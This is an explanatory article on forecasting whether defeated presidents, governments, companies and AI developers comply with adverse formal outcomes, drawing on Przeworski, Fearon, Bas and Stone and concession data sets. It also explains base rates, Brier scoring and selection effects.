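# Forecasting whether powerful actors will honour formal outcomes they lose

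## What it means to honour an outcome one has lost

A formal outcome is a result that an agreed procedure produces, such as an election result, a court ruling, a regulator's order or a board vote. A president who has just lost a vote still commands the army, and a ministry that has just lost a case still runs the policy the judges rejected, so the outcome takes effect only if the loser accepts it or someone else can enforce it. Forecasters try to predict which losers will accept, mostly for presidents and governments, and more recently for companies that build artificial intelligence. This is hard partly because losers can do more than simply accept or refuse, and partly because the losers available for study are an unrepresentative sample.

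*Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) starts with two pairs of presidents. George H. W. Bush lost the American election of 3 November 1992 and said that night that "the people have spoken" (transcript, George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992). He had already telephoned Bill Clinton, and he promised a smooth transition. Nicolas Sarkozy lost the French election in 2012 and conceded within 30 minutes of the polls closing, according to DW's *Hollande ousts Sarkozy*.

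Slobodan Milošević lost the Yugoslav presidential election of 24 September 2000, but an electoral committee that his government controlled announced that no candidate had passed 50% and that a run-off would follow. He resigned on 5 October, when several hundred thousand protesters were in Belgrade and the parliament building had been partly burned. In Georgia in November 2003, protesters stormed parliament, and Eduard Shevardnadze declared a state of emergency and refused to hand over power. DW reported his resignation the next day.

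Little and colleagues identify three differences. First, Bush and Sarkozy lost clearly and nobody seriously doubted that they would accept it, whereas Milošević and Shevardnadze initially claimed victory. Second, Milošević and Shevardnadze left office only after citizens took to the streets. Third, accusations of massive fraud fuelled those protests, while the American and French votes had a reputation for being clean. The Georgian case fits a little loosely because the disputed vote of 2 November was parliamentary, as RFE/RL reported. Shevardnadze's own job was not on the ballot, so he was at first refusing a demand from protesters.

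### From compliance to open defiance

An adverse outcome is a formal outcome that goes against the actor in question. Compliance means doing what that outcome requires, in substance and on time, whether or not the actor agrees with it. Al Gore contested the 2000 American presidential result for five weeks and lost in the Supreme Court. He then said, in a speech reproduced by The History Place, "while I strongly disagree with the court's decision, I accept it". His five-week challenge was not a breach either, because an appeal is part of the procedure.

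An actor evades an outcome when it avoids the outcome's effect without openly rejecting it, whether by delaying, reading the outcome narrowly or substituting something else. Milošević's run-off was a substitution. Between the vote and the protests, he also offered to resign when his term expired in June 2001, which was a delay. Much of what governments do after losing in court falls near the border between evasion and compliance. Spriggs (1997), in *Explaining federal bureaucratic compliance with supreme court opinions*, found that American agencies generally comply with the Supreme Court but sometimes do so in self-interested ways, weighing the advantages and drawbacks of each possible response.

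Judges can make compliance harder to tell from evasion by writing vague orders. *Rational Remedies* (2019), a study of orders telling states how to meet their international obligations, found that judges write less clear orders when they are unsure how a policy change should come about, and that this affects compliance. Vague wording takes some pressure off the state but lets it use its local knowledge of what will work. A government that has done half of what a vague order required might be evading it, or might be making a fair attempt to follow poor instructions.

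Open defiance is an announced or unmistakable refusal to comply. Momir Bulatović, president of Montenegro, lost a run-off in October 1997 by 49.2% to 50.8%. He called the vote fraudulent and refused to recognise it, though international observers called it generally fair. His rival took office anyway, amid violent protests.

A ruler who falsifies the count poses a problem for these definitions, because the official result shows no loss. In *Classifying Political Regimes*, Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues (1996) repeat a remark to an opponent attributed to the Nicaraguan ruler Somoza, "perhaps you won the voting, but I won the counting". It is sensible to ask who won under the agreed rules and to class the falsified count as resistance to that result. Otherwise the most thorough cheats would be left out of the record because they never officially lost.

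Concession, a losing candidate's public statement admitting defeat, is not part of this scale because what a loser says can differ from what the loser does. Bulatović left office without conceding. Yahya Jammeh of the Gambia conceded on television in December 2016, then rejected the result a week later. Even in the smooth French case, there was a gap between the concession and the handover. The Independent noted that the official transfer only had to take place by the Wednesday of the following week.

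The political scientist Adam Przeworski, as summarised by Good Authority, defines non-compliance more broadly, to include attempts to destroy other people's confidence in the institutions as well as attempts to overturn a result. A president who leaves on the due date while insisting that the vote was stolen has complied in the narrow sense but not in Przeworski's. The narrow sense is easier to forecast because observers can check whether the president left office on time.

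The definition chosen also affects how often losers are counted as refusing. *Presidential Election Concessions* covers concessions worldwide from 1980 to 2024. *Challenge or Consent?* (2016) records whether losing parties accepted or challenged results in 66 countries in 2012 and 2013. International IDEA's *Disputed Elections data set* (2024) separates boycotts, refusals to concede, legal challenges, violence with civilian deaths, and riots or protests after the vote. Someone who takes a refusal rate from one of these sources and applies it to another kind of event will start the forecast from the wrong base rate.

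### How forecasters state and score a prediction

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined class of past cases, so it depends heavily on which class is chosen. One such event is alternation, a change of the governing party or leader through an election. In LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), Przeworski counted only peaceful transfers from one party to another through an election, and found that sixty-eight countries, including China and Russia, had never had one as of 2008. For a forecast about Russia, that is a much more pessimistic starting point than the record of all presidents who have ever lost.

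A conditional forecast is the probability of something happening if a stated event happens first. If a president has a 25% chance of losing, and a 20% chance of refusing to leave if she loses, the conditional forecast of refusal is 20%, while the chance that she both loses and refuses is 5%. A conditional indicator is something observable before the outcome that changes the probability that an actor will comply if they lose. One example is whether the previous incumbent gave up power voluntarily. Using 932 elections held between 1945 and 2008, Bas and Stone estimate in *Probabilistic Democracy* that a defeated leader was 23.5 percentage points more likely to step down if the previous incumbent had done so.

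Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little lists several of the many events that Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, has asked experts about. One is whether disputes over an election escalate to political violence that kills more than ten people nationwide, which two strangers could check and agree on. Another is whether Donald Trump "attempts to stay in power" beyond January 2029. The answer to that question depends heavily on what counts as an attempt, since a lawsuit, a speech and an order to the army might all qualify, or only the order might.

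Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and the rate at which events occur. To check it, you can group all the forecasts between, say, 20% and 30% and see whether roughly a quarter of those events happened. Mean squared error, also called the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so a lower score is better.

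Suppose a forecaster gives three defeated leaders a 10%, 20% and 70% chance of refusing to leave. The first two leave and the third refuses. The squared gaps are:

- 0.10² = 0.01
- 0.20² = 0.04
- (1 − 0.70)² = 0.09

The mean is 0.14 / 3, or about 0.05. Had the third leader also left, the last gap would have been 0.70² = 0.49 and the mean 0.18. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. (An older version of the formula adds up the error for both possible results, which doubles every number, so scores from different studies need checking before anyone compares them.)

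When refusals are rare, a Brier score of 0.25 is very easy to beat. If one loser in ten refuses, a forecaster who gives everyone a 10% chance of refusing will be perfectly calibrated and average 0.09, without being able to tell which losers are more likely to refuse. A harder and more useful test is whether a forecaster's indicators predict refusals better than the base rate does.

### Four links in the chain

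For a ruler to keep power after losing, four things have to happen in order:

1. The procedure is allowed to run.
2. The actor loses.
3. The actor resists, given the loss.
4. The resistance succeeds.

The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the four probabilities, each assuming that the earlier events have happened. With invented figures of 90%, 30%, 20% and 40%, the chance of a successful refusal is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4, or about 2%, and the chance of any refusal is about 5%. If the polls move and the chance of losing doubles from 30% to 60%, both chances of refusal double, although the ruler's willingness to leave has not changed. A rise in the headline probability of refusal during a campaign may therefore reflect only a change in the polls.

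The links influence one another. Rulers who expect to lose may stop the vote, and those who expect resistance to fail have less reason to try it. In Little and colleagues' model, an incumbent may step down at once simply because a mass protest would otherwise follow. Bas and Stone find that some voters who want a leader gone vote for her anyway, because they fear the conflict that would follow if she lost and refused to leave. The version of their model in which voters anticipate refusal fitted better than the version in which voters ignore it in 541 of the 932 elections.

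Whether an actor will honour an outcome it has lost is a question about the third link. Pollsters and lawyers already work on predicting who will lose. The fourth link depends on soldiers, officials, crowds and foreign governments as much as on the loser, and it affects compliance mainly through what the loser expects them to do. The third link is also the hardest to observe, because it can be observed only after somebody has lost.

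### Why the losers on record are an unusual group

Alvarez and colleagues met this difficulty when they sorted 141 countries into democracies and dictatorships for the years up to 1990. Botswana held multiparty elections with little repression and no exceptional allegations of fraud, but the same party had won every one since independence. Its record up to then could not show whether that party would hand over power if it lost, as Japan's ruling party did after a long run of victories, or hold on to it, as Malaysia's governing coalition did in 1969. The Malaysian coalition failed to win a majority of the vote, declared a state of emergency, closed parliament and rewrote the rules to prevent a repeat. In South Korea, President Park closed the legislature after his share of seats fell from 74.3% in 1967 to 55.4% in 1971.

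Their explanation is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the observed cases are not a fair sample. Suppose rulers like winning elections but would rather keep power by force than lose it. They will hold the vote only if they expect to win. The countries that hold regular elections will then include some whose rulers would never accept defeat but seldom show it. Alvarez and colleagues cautiously classed such regimes as dictatorships. That rule alone determined the classification of 389 of their 4,730 country-years.

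Botswana's ruling party lost the 2024 election, and President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded gracefully, according to the Journal of Democracy. This does not by itself show that the cautious rule had been wrong about Botswana all along, because a party willing to leave office in 2024 might not have been willing in 1990. Alvarez and colleagues had themselves called this kind of backward inference a leap.

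A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can get. Suppose 50 rulers would lose a fair vote, and 30 of them would leave office while 20 would refuse. The 30 who would leave all hold the vote, lose and leave. Of the other 20, 16 foresee defeat and cancel the vote, while four misjudge their popularity, lose and refuse to leave. The record then shows four refusals in 34 defeats, a rate of 12%, although 40% of the original group would have refused.

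Which figure to use depends on the actor. For the next ruler who lets a vote go ahead and loses it, 12% is a reasonable starting point, because it comes from rulers who made the same choice. It is far too low for an actor who had no power to cancel the procedure, or for a ruler whom outside pressure forced into an election she would otherwise have avoided.

Bas and Stone try to get around the filter by estimating the third link directly. Their data show only whether a leader stepped down after an election. The probability of that is the chance that voters reject the leader multiplied by the chance that the leader then goes. To separate these two chances, they assume that certain factors affect only the voters or only the leader. They also set some cases by hand, for example treating American elections as fair and Zimbabwe's in 2008 as manipulated. For a leader with typical characteristics,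 the estimated chance of stepping down after a loss is 0.69. For Vladimir Putin it is 0.36 in 2000 and 0.44 in 2004. These are informed guesses about an event that has not occurred, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. The model also has no fourth link, because it treats a leader who manipulates the result as always staying in power, so a case like Milošević's does not fit it naturally.

Among states, the filter often affects what the obligation requires. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that governments mostly keep their treaties, but argued that this is often because they write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A long record of complying with easy demands is therefore weak evidence that a government will comply with a hard one.

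### Losers of different kinds

Defeated presidents, governments that lose in court, companies under a regulator's order and AI developers facing an oversight outcome (a formal outcome that restricts or corrects a developer or user of AI) are worth comparing because each still controls what the outcome requires it to give up or change. Each can weigh obeying against delaying or refusing. They differ in who can compel them, how much they stand to lose, and whether they will face the same contest again.

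| Loser | Who enforces | What the loser gives up | Does the contest repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election loser | Nobody above the state; soldiers, officials and crowds decide | Office, sometimes personal safety | Yes, if the winner keeps holding elections |
| Government in court | Officials who answer to the government itself | Usually one policy | Yes, often before the same judges |
| Company | A state with fines, licences and police | Money, a product or a merger | Yes, often with the same regulator |
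| AI developer | A state for legal duties; for internal rules, the developer's own board or staff | A release, a training run or control of the firm | Usually, unless one lead proves decisive |

Repetition matters because, in Przeworski's account, losers accept defeat when they expect to compete again under the same rules and might win next time. That gives a party with another election in four years a strong reason to accept a loss, but it gives little reason to a ruler who expects prison. Companies differ from presidents in how decisions against them are enforced. A firm that ignores a regulator faces a state much stronger than itself, so a good record of corporate compliance may reflect the state's strength more than the firm's willingness to comply. An AI developer bound by a statute is in a similar position. A developer bound only by a rule it wrote for itself is more like a government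 that loses in court, because the people who would have to carry out the decision work for the losing side.

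## Theory: when complying beats fighting

Adam Przeworski's explanation of why losers leave office assumes that they would rather stay. His *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999) replaces the election with a coin toss to show that losers may accept a result even if it expresses nobody's will. The incumbent stays on heads and leaves on tails, and whoever wins takes what the constitution allows for one term and then has to toss again. The losing side may accept defeat because it could win the next toss and a fight would be damaging. For similar reasons, the winner may prefer tossing again to provoking a revolt. Przeworski calls this arrangement self-enforcing, meaning that each side obeys the rule because it does better by obeying than by breaking it, with no outside enforcer.

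### The loser's calculation

In a later chapter, *How Democracy Works*, Przeworski lists what a loser weighs: the chance of prevailing by force, the cost of fighting, the loss from living under the other side's government, and the chance of winning next time. A simple way to combine these is that the loser complies when

payoff of losing + (discount × chance of winning next time × value of office)

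is at least as large as

(chance of winning a fight × value of office) − cost of fighting.

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks future gains, because people care less about what they get later. Suppose office is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and the discount is 0.9. The loser has a 0.4 chance of returning at the next election and a 0.5 chance of winning a fight, and fighting takes away 20 whether the loser wins or not. Complying is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36, and fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30. The loser therefore complies, though the margin is small. Fighting would be the better choice if the chance of returning fell below a third, or if the chance of winning a fight rose above 56%.

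If a loser who complies now goes to prison, with a payoff of −30, complying is worth −30 + 36 = 6. Fighting is still worth 30, so the loser fights. This comparison slightly favours fighting because it assumes that failed rebels avoid prison. If they go to prison too, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−30) − 20 = 15, which is still more than 6. If failed rebels do avoid prison, a believable promise of immunity would raise the value of complying back to 36, and the loser would comply. Without that promise, the loser would comply only if the chance of winning a fight dropped to about a quarter.

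The value of office affects the payoffs from both complying and fighting, and raising it can lead an actor who would have complied to fight instead. If office is worth 200 and everything else in the original example stays the same, complying is worth 72 and fighting 80. Przeworski therefore argues that elections settle conflicts peacefully when something is at stake, but not too much. In Gultasli's interview *Professor Przeworski*, conducted after the Hungarian government's election defeat in 2026, he said that the stakes of elections had risen in recent years, although he saw a real danger to democracy mainly in the United States.

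The calculation above covers only one election. The political scientist James Fearon extends it to repeated elections in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006). In his model, two parties can keep holding elections indefinitely, or either can try to seize power permanently through a fight that destroys part of the country's wealth. Each party prefers elections if its chance of winning them is at least its chance of winning a fight multiplied by the share of wealth that would survive. Suppose the rich would win a fight 70% of the time and fighting would destroy a fifth of the wealth. The rich need to win at least 56% of elections, and the poor at least 24%, so the system holds if the rich win between 56% and 76%. If fighting would destroy half the wealth, the range widens to 35–85%. Each party's popularity therefore has to be roughly in line with its strength. Relatedly, in Grossman (2002), *Constitution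 or Conflict?*, a self-enforcing constitution is easier to design if no side has a big advantage in civil conflict.

Votes also give some information about strength. Przeworski describes voting as "flexing muscles". If all citizens are equally strong, the count shows roughly who would win a fight, and a badly beaten party learns that it would probably lose one. He concedes that the count becomes a poor guide once trained professionals do the fighting. A president who loses by twenty points but keeps the army's support may still think she would win a fight.

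A party may enter an election and later refuse to honour the result. Przeworski argues that this can happen because neither side knows the result in advance. The party can sincerely expect to gain from the election, lose it, and then find that life under the winner is worse than what it could get by fighting. Its opponents, who might have stayed away had they foreseen this, can wrongly expect it to find a loss tolerable. Agreeing to a procedure, or even promising to respect its result, is therefore weaker evidence of later compliance than it looks.

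### How other people make refusal fail

The 0.5 chance of winning a fight depends mostly on what soldiers, officials and citizens do, and each of them would rather not be alone on the losing side. Several theorists have therefore modelled compliance as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, considers a ruler and two groups of citizens. Challenging the ruler is costly and works only if both groups take part. The ruler can violate one group's rights and share some of the gains with the other, which then has a reason not to join a challenge. A ruler who expects this will violate those rights. In another possible equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from alone), each group defends the other even when it has profited from the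 violation, because it expects that otherwise the other group won't defend it next time. The ruler anticipates this and respects both groups' rights.

To get to that second pattern, the groups have to agree on what counts as a violation, which is hard because they want different things and the same act can hurt one and help the other. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that law can supply the shared standard, so that ordinary people know when to withdraw their cooperation from a rule-breaker. In their model, this works only if the law has certain features, including clarity, openness and stability. Ecuador once lacked such a standard when three people could each claim, with some justification, to be president and the Supreme Court refused to choose between them, so citizens ready to resist a usurper would not have known whom to resist.

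Fearon uses a model to explain what elections add. In it, a ruler divides a fixed sum each year between herself and the citizens, and she loses power only if enough of them protest together.

1. If everyone can see the whole division, citizens can revolt whenever she cheats anyone. With a discount of 0.9, she will then hand over as much as 90% of the sum, since keeping 10% every year is worth as much to her as taking everything once and losing power.
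2. If citizens see only their own share, somebody she has cheated cannot tell whether she has cheated others. Where small protests go unnoticed, the only equilibria without protest are ones in which she gives the citizens nothing.
3. If there is a fixed date for elections, everyone can see whether she holds one, so cancelling it gives all the citizens the same cue to revolt. The count then pools what they know separately about how she has treated them.
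4. If she loses and stays, everyone can see that too. She expects a revolt that would remove her anyway, so she leaves without one.

In Fearon's account, the public reduces the loser's chance of winning a fight to nearly zero, so the loser will comply even without the hope of returning to power that Przeworski's account requires. Fearon also objects that Przeworski does not explain why anyone would hold elections, when a coin toss or an agreed division of the spoils would share out power just as well. Przeworski replies that no agreement can cover every future decision, so the parties take turns deciding whatever the agreement leaves open. Fearon finds elections a "bizarrely elaborate" way to do that. The dispute matters to forecasters mainly because it affects whether they should look at the loser's future prospects, as Przeworski's account implies, or at the public's ability to act together,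 as Fearon's does.

Little and colleagues treat the election result purely as a signal of the incumbent's popularity. Some citizens dislike her enough to protest whatever happens, some will never protest, and moderates join only if they think the protest is likely to succeed. When the result measures her popularity precisely and is fairly close, the moderates may either all protest or all stay home, in each case because they expect the others to do the same. A legal threshold such as 50% can then settle which happens, and the incumbent obeys it because she knows the moderates would protest if she fell short and stayed in office.

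When the result is a vague signal, moderates cannot coordinate like this. The incumbent still leaves if she does badly enough, but the vote share at which she goes no longer has much to do with the law. She might leave with any share under 50% when protesting carries little risk, and stay with 40% when it is dangerous. Little and colleagues suggest Algeria in 1991 as an example. An Islamist party won more than twice as many votes as any rival in the first round and the army cancelled the second, but it might have accepted a still larger victory.

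Their incumbent can also leave after the protests, and a made-up example shows why the terms of her exit matter. Suppose staying in office without protest is worth 1, leaving at once is worth 0.7, and a protest's harm to her equals the share of potential protesters who turn out. If leaving after a protest spares her 60% of that harm, she gives way only when turnout exceeds half. If a more comfortable retirement raises the value of leaving to 0.85, the threshold falls to a quarter. In the first case, a turnout between 30% and 50% keeps her in office but makes her wish she had left on election night. Leaving at that point would be worth less than 0.7 because she would still bear 40% of the protest's harm.

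Fraud weakens all of this because it makes the result harder to interpret. Fearon thinks the most dangerous method is gradual: a ruler bans one candidate, buys one television station and inflates a few vote counts, and no single step is bad enough to make everybody protest. Przeworski similarly says in the interview with Gultasli that opponents who protest early look undemocratic, because the government has just won an election, and that by the time the danger is obvious the government may be too strong to remove. Credible election monitors can help by giving citizens a common view of how much cheating took place, though Fearon notes that rival monitoring groups often contradict each other.

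The people who need to coordinate may be elites rather than the general public. In Myerson (2008), *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, a leader's own supporters hold him to his promises, which works if they can judge him together. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) derives elections as a way for elites to share power, without any threat of revolt by citizens. The absence of protests is therefore not a reliable sign that a ruler's refusal to leave will succeed, since generals and party bosses may already have agreed that she has to go.

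### Courts, companies and states

A government that loses in court can weigh complying against fighting, as a defeated party does. In *How Democracy Works*, Przeworski argues that the government obeys when it believes the court is impartial and might rule in its favour in a future case. If the court is blatantly partisan, the government no longer has that reason to obey.

In the political scientist Georg Vanberg's model of constitutional courts, compliance depends on voters. The court has no police of its own, so a government will evade a ruling unless voters would punish it for doing so. They will punish it only if they support the court and can see what the government has done. Suppose evasion preserves a policy worth 10 to the government, which would lose 30 if voters noticed. The government can then expect to gain from evasion if the chance of their noticing is below a third. A ruling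 on an obscure tax formula is therefore at more risk than one ordering the government to release a famous prisoner. If voters side with the government against the court, the loss may fall from 30 to 5, and the government then gains from evasion even if voters are certain to notice.

Judges can anticipate this and may avoid rulings they expect the government to ignore. This creates a selection effect much like the one in elections, so a court whose rulings are always obeyed may be powerful, or may just be careful about what it orders.

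For companies, economists usually start from a model of deterrence that goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. A firm complies if the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from breach. Suppose ignoring an order would earn a firm $50 million and the fine is $200 million. With a 20% chance of paying, the expected penalty is $40 million, so the firm profits from breach. With a 30% chance, it is $60 million, so the firm should comply. But if appeals delay the fine by five years and the firm discounts by a factor of 0.9 a year, that $60 million is worth only about $35 million today, so a firm can profit from breach even if it expects to lose every appeal.

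This model works only if someone is willing and able to impose the penalty. Hadfield and Weingast point out that Becker and George Stigler worried in 1974 that a violator could bribe the enforcer. The model also treats the firm as one decision-maker, although a manager who might go to prison could see the matter very differently from the shareholders.

States have no central enforcer. Hadfield and Weingast survey the substitutes that scholars have proposed: reciprocity, in which a state answers a breach with one of its own; reputation, in which other states become less willing to make agreements with the offender; and outcasting, in which they shut it out of the benefits of cooperation. In each case, the offender gains once and then faces repeated losses. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, losing one unit in every future round is equivalent to losing nine units today, so a breach that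 gains eight leaves the state worse off. With a factor of 0.8, the future losses are equivalent to only four units today, and the same breach leaves it better off. A government that expects to fall within the year might discount the future far more steeply.

Some sceptics think that states comply with international law only where it suits domestic interests anyway. This is hard to refute with compliance rates because, as Downs and colleagues argued, the rates can be high when treaties require states to change little.

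### Indicators the models imply

Most quantities in these models have some observable counterpart that a forecaster could check before the outcome.

| Quantity | What to look at beforehand | Compliance is likelier if |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of losing | Pending prosecutions, immunity, prospects outside office | The loser can retire safely |
| Chance of winning later | Term limits, changes to election rules, past comebacks | The loser can realistically return |
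| Value of office | Powers and income that come with it, distance between the parties | The stakes are moderate |
| Chance of winning a fight | Loyalty of soldiers and officials, size of the loser's vote | Few would follow the loser |
| Cost of fighting | National wealth, likely sanctions | There is a lot to destroy |
| Visibility of a breach | Clear rules, a trusted count, monitors, a free press | Everyone would notice at once |
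| Support for the court | Polls, its record of ruling for both sides | Voters would side with the judges |
| Expected penalty for a firm | Size, likelihood and speed of sanctions | It exceeds the gain from breach |
| Future dealings between states | Trade, shared treaties, capacity to retaliate | The loser needs the other states |

Bas and Stone offer some support for the election rows. A one-standard-deviation rise in political polarisation lowers the estimated chance that a defeated leader steps down by about 12 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation rise in income per head, about $10,000, raises it by 20 points. Leaders with a military background are about 23 points less likely to step down, which fits the idea that they have better odds in a fight. However, two more direct measures of the means of repression, military personnel per head and the share of people living in cities, had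 no statistically significant effect.

The evidence on unsafe retirement is weaker than it looks. Defeated leaders became less likely to step down as more countries ratified the Convention Against Torture, which makes it easier to prosecute a former dictator who has fled abroad. A rise in the share of ratifying countries from 24% to 53% is associated with a drop of about 16 points in the chance that a defeated leader steps down. But that share is nearly the same for every leader in a given year, so almost anything else that changed over the decades could explain the drop.

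Przeworski reported in 1999 that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, and he told Gultasli that Thailand, at a slightly higher income, is the only exception since. In *Democracy as an equilibrium*, Przeworski (2005) argues that people in rich countries have too much to lose by turning against democracy. But rich countries also tend to have better courts, older parties and more reliable vote counts, so the pattern does not establish that their democracies survive because people have too much to lose by fighting.

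### What the models cannot settle

Coordination models can explain why a rule holds, but they tend to have several equilibria, so they often can't predict whether it will hold even when the payoffs are perfectly known. In Fearon's simplest model, the same ruler and citizens can end up sharing 90% of the sum or living under a dictatorship in which nobody protests because nobody expects anyone else to. The model by Little and colleagues requires more than one equilibrium, because a legal threshold matters only if citizens could respond to the same result in different ways.

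The outcome depends on what people believe about each other, and these beliefs can change much faster than the indicators in the table. The share of the world's countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half between 1989 and 1992. Of the 31 transitions in those years, 18 happened outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Fearon argues that so many countries are very unlikely to have crossed a threshold of income or equality at the same time, and that people probably learned from events abroad what they could do together. He does not say that his models explain how this spread, but a forecaster relying only on slow-moving economic measures would have had little warning.

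Beliefs are also hard to observe before the event. Generals have good reasons not to tell a pollster whom they would obey, and some may not know. Inferring beliefs from the outcome does not help with forecasting, because any outcome can be explained that way afterwards. If a president left, for example, one can always say she must have thought she would lose a fight.

The theory also gives no rate. The 36 and 30 in the worked example come from invented inputs, and Przeworski's argument doesn't establish how many real losers fall on each side of the line. Bas and Stone's estimates do give a rate, but it depends heavily on the data used. Using only elections from before 1990 raises Putin's estimated chance of stepping down after a loss in 2000–2004 from 0.36–0.44 to 0.70–0.76. The estimates from the older data put less weight on a military background (Putin counts as having one because he was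 a KGB colonel) and more on living in an urbanised country. A model with sensible variables can therefore still give badly misleading probabilities when the world changes.

### Norms and habit

Many scholars doubt that losers make any such calculation. They think most people comply because they believe they should, or because it is customary. Hadfield and Weingast cite the psychologist Tom Tyler's evidence that people are more likely to obey legal rules that they believe treat them fairly. Postwar political scientists likewise attributed stable democracy largely to democratic culture. It seems unlikely that George H. W. Bush considered whether the army would back him before he conceded to Bill Clinton in 1992.

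Przeworski writes that he knows of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people more willing to obey the result. Fearon adds that the temptations of power are strong, and that in a bitter contest almost any faction can convince itself that keeping the other side out is right. Hadfield and Weingast object that appeals to a taste for obeying the law don't explain where the taste comes from. Tyler's findings also concern people in general rather than leaders who could lose high office.

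The two views are harder to separate than this exchange suggests. The calculation can include a norm as a penalty for breaking it. If the loser facing prison in the earlier example would feel shame worth 25 at refusing, fighting is worth 5 and complying is worth 6, so she complies. But anyone can choose an amount of shame that produces the observed outcome. Przeworski himself, as summarised by Good Authority, describes a settled democracy as one where "no one can imagine acting outside the democratic institutions", which sounds much like habit. Bas and Stone's finding that an earlier voluntary handover predicts the next one also fits both views, because a handover could strengthen a norm or make a future comeback look more likely.

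The inequality and habit lead to different forecasts when the payoffs change suddenly. If prosecutors charge a president a month before she loses an election, the chance that she leaves office should fall sharply if she is weighing the payoffs, but change little if she is following a strong habit. Historical records allow only a rough test of this, because nobody observes what the loser could have won by fighting.

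India offers one suggestive case. In 1975 a court found that Indira Gandhi had used government resources in her campaign and ruled her election to parliament illegal. She refused to resign and ruled under a state of emergency for two years. She then called an election that she expected to win, lost it, and stepped down. A general habit of obeying formal outcomes cannot explain both decisions. Przeworski's idea that votes indicate each side's strength explains them better, because she could learn from the election, but not from the court's ruling, how many people would resist her. But she may also have felt obliged to obey voters but not a judge, which would explain the same behaviour.

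## Historical records: how often election losers leave or concede

Historical data sets provide the rates that the theory lacks, but they measure several different events: a change of governing party, a concession speech, a dispute over the result, or an attempt to outstay a term limit. None directly counts how often defeated leaders leave office on time, so a forecaster has to work out how closely each event corresponds to that outcome.

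### Changes of party since 1788

Przeworski analysed about 3,000 elections worldwide between 1788 and 2008. He divided each country's history into "electoral spells", periods in which it held elections regularly without a coup, civil war or other major constitutional violation, and counted the alternations in power in each spell. The first alternation took nine elections on average, the second another 3.4 and the third another 2.3.

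He thinks the first alternation is the hardest because nobody yet knows what happens to a ruler who loses. When he told a Polish communist reformer that the regime would lose a competitive election, the man replied that what mattered was "what we would lose". After one alternation, the new rulers have at least seen their opponents give up power.

If the chance of alternation were constant at each stage, those waiting times would correspond to about 11% per election before the first alternation, 29% after one and 43% after two. An alternation requires the incumbent both to lose and to leave, so these percentages are not compliance rates. Przeworski says first alternations are rare partly because defeated incumbents often stay, but he attributes the later increase mainly to incumbents becoming more willing to face real competition. Most of the rise from 11% to 43% is therefore weak evidence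 of what a ruler will do after losing.

Constitutional breakdowns also became rarer as alternations accumulated. Five spells ended after three alternations, including Germany's in 1933, and four ended after four. Chile's ended after five in 1973 and Italy's after six in 1922, and no spell with more than six broke down. That maximum depends on a few coding decisions. Przeworski would consider dropping Italy, where the parties had arranged the alternations among themselves, which would lower the maximum to five. Adding France in 1940, when the Vichy regime replaced the republic, would raise it to nine. He would also consider dropping Norway because Germany invaded it in 1940, but this would not change the maximum, since Norway's spell ended after only four alternations.

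He concludes that the habit of alternation is "addictive", but much of the pattern could arise because fragile countries drop out early. Suppose half of all countries never break down, and the other half have a 20% risk of breaking down between one alternation and the next. The average risk starts at 10%. After six alternations, only about a quarter of the fragile countries are left, so the average risk has fallen to about 4%, although no country has become safer. Under either explanation, a long run of alternations is reassuring to a forecaster who knows nothing else about a country, but it should count for less if she knows that the country is rich and has independent courts.

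The data stop in 2008, and later events only partly fit the pattern. Georgia in 2012 and Botswana in 2024, for example, had their first alternations without a breakdown. Little and colleagues report that observers hailed Georgia's as the first democratic transfer of power in the Caucasus. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a count by Tiziana Corda in which Africa had more democratic alternations than coups between 2019 and 2024.

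The United States, which had been through more than a dozen alternations since its civil war, was the hardest test of Przeworski's threshold. History News Network could once write that no American presidential candidate had ever refused to concede after officials had counted the votes and courts had settled the challenges. Donald Trump then rejected his defeat in 2020 and a crowd stormed the Capitol, but his opponent took office on schedule. The threshold still held, because it concerns breakdowns of democracy and does not imply that every loser in an old democracy will accept the result. Anyone who read the American record as a 0% chance of refusal was badly wrong. Even 100 cases without a refusal are compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

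A handful of prominent elections is a weak check on a study of 3,000 elections. Our World in Data's *Elections recently led to a change in government* (2026) draws on a data set of electoral turnovers from 1789 to 2025, which researchers could use to redo the count properly. The indicator it publishes is cruder, since it records only whether a country has had a turnover in the past 12 years.

### Concession speeches

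*Presidential Election Concessions*, by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, sorts the response of the best-placed losing candidate in each presidential election into one of three groups. A strong concession explicitly admits defeat, a weak one refers to it vaguely, and "no concession" means the candidate either refused to concede or said nothing. The version Meng presented in October 2024 covered 638 elections in 107 countries between 1980 and 2020, and the latest version extends to 2024.

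Strong concessions have become more common over the past two decades and exceeded 60% between 2020 and 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Little says that the increase comes primarily from unfair elections. A candidate who concedes after an unfair vote may be afraid or may have made a deal with the winner, so the increase is not necessarily good news.

Election losers concede more often in democracies than in autocracies. Part of that gap comes from challengers who refuse to concede because they do not want to legitimise a fraud. If the ruler falsified the count, such a challenger may have won under the agreed rules, in which case refusing to concede does not breach them. The figures for autocracies therefore include both losers who resist the result and winners whom the government cheated, and the coding cannot separate the two groups.

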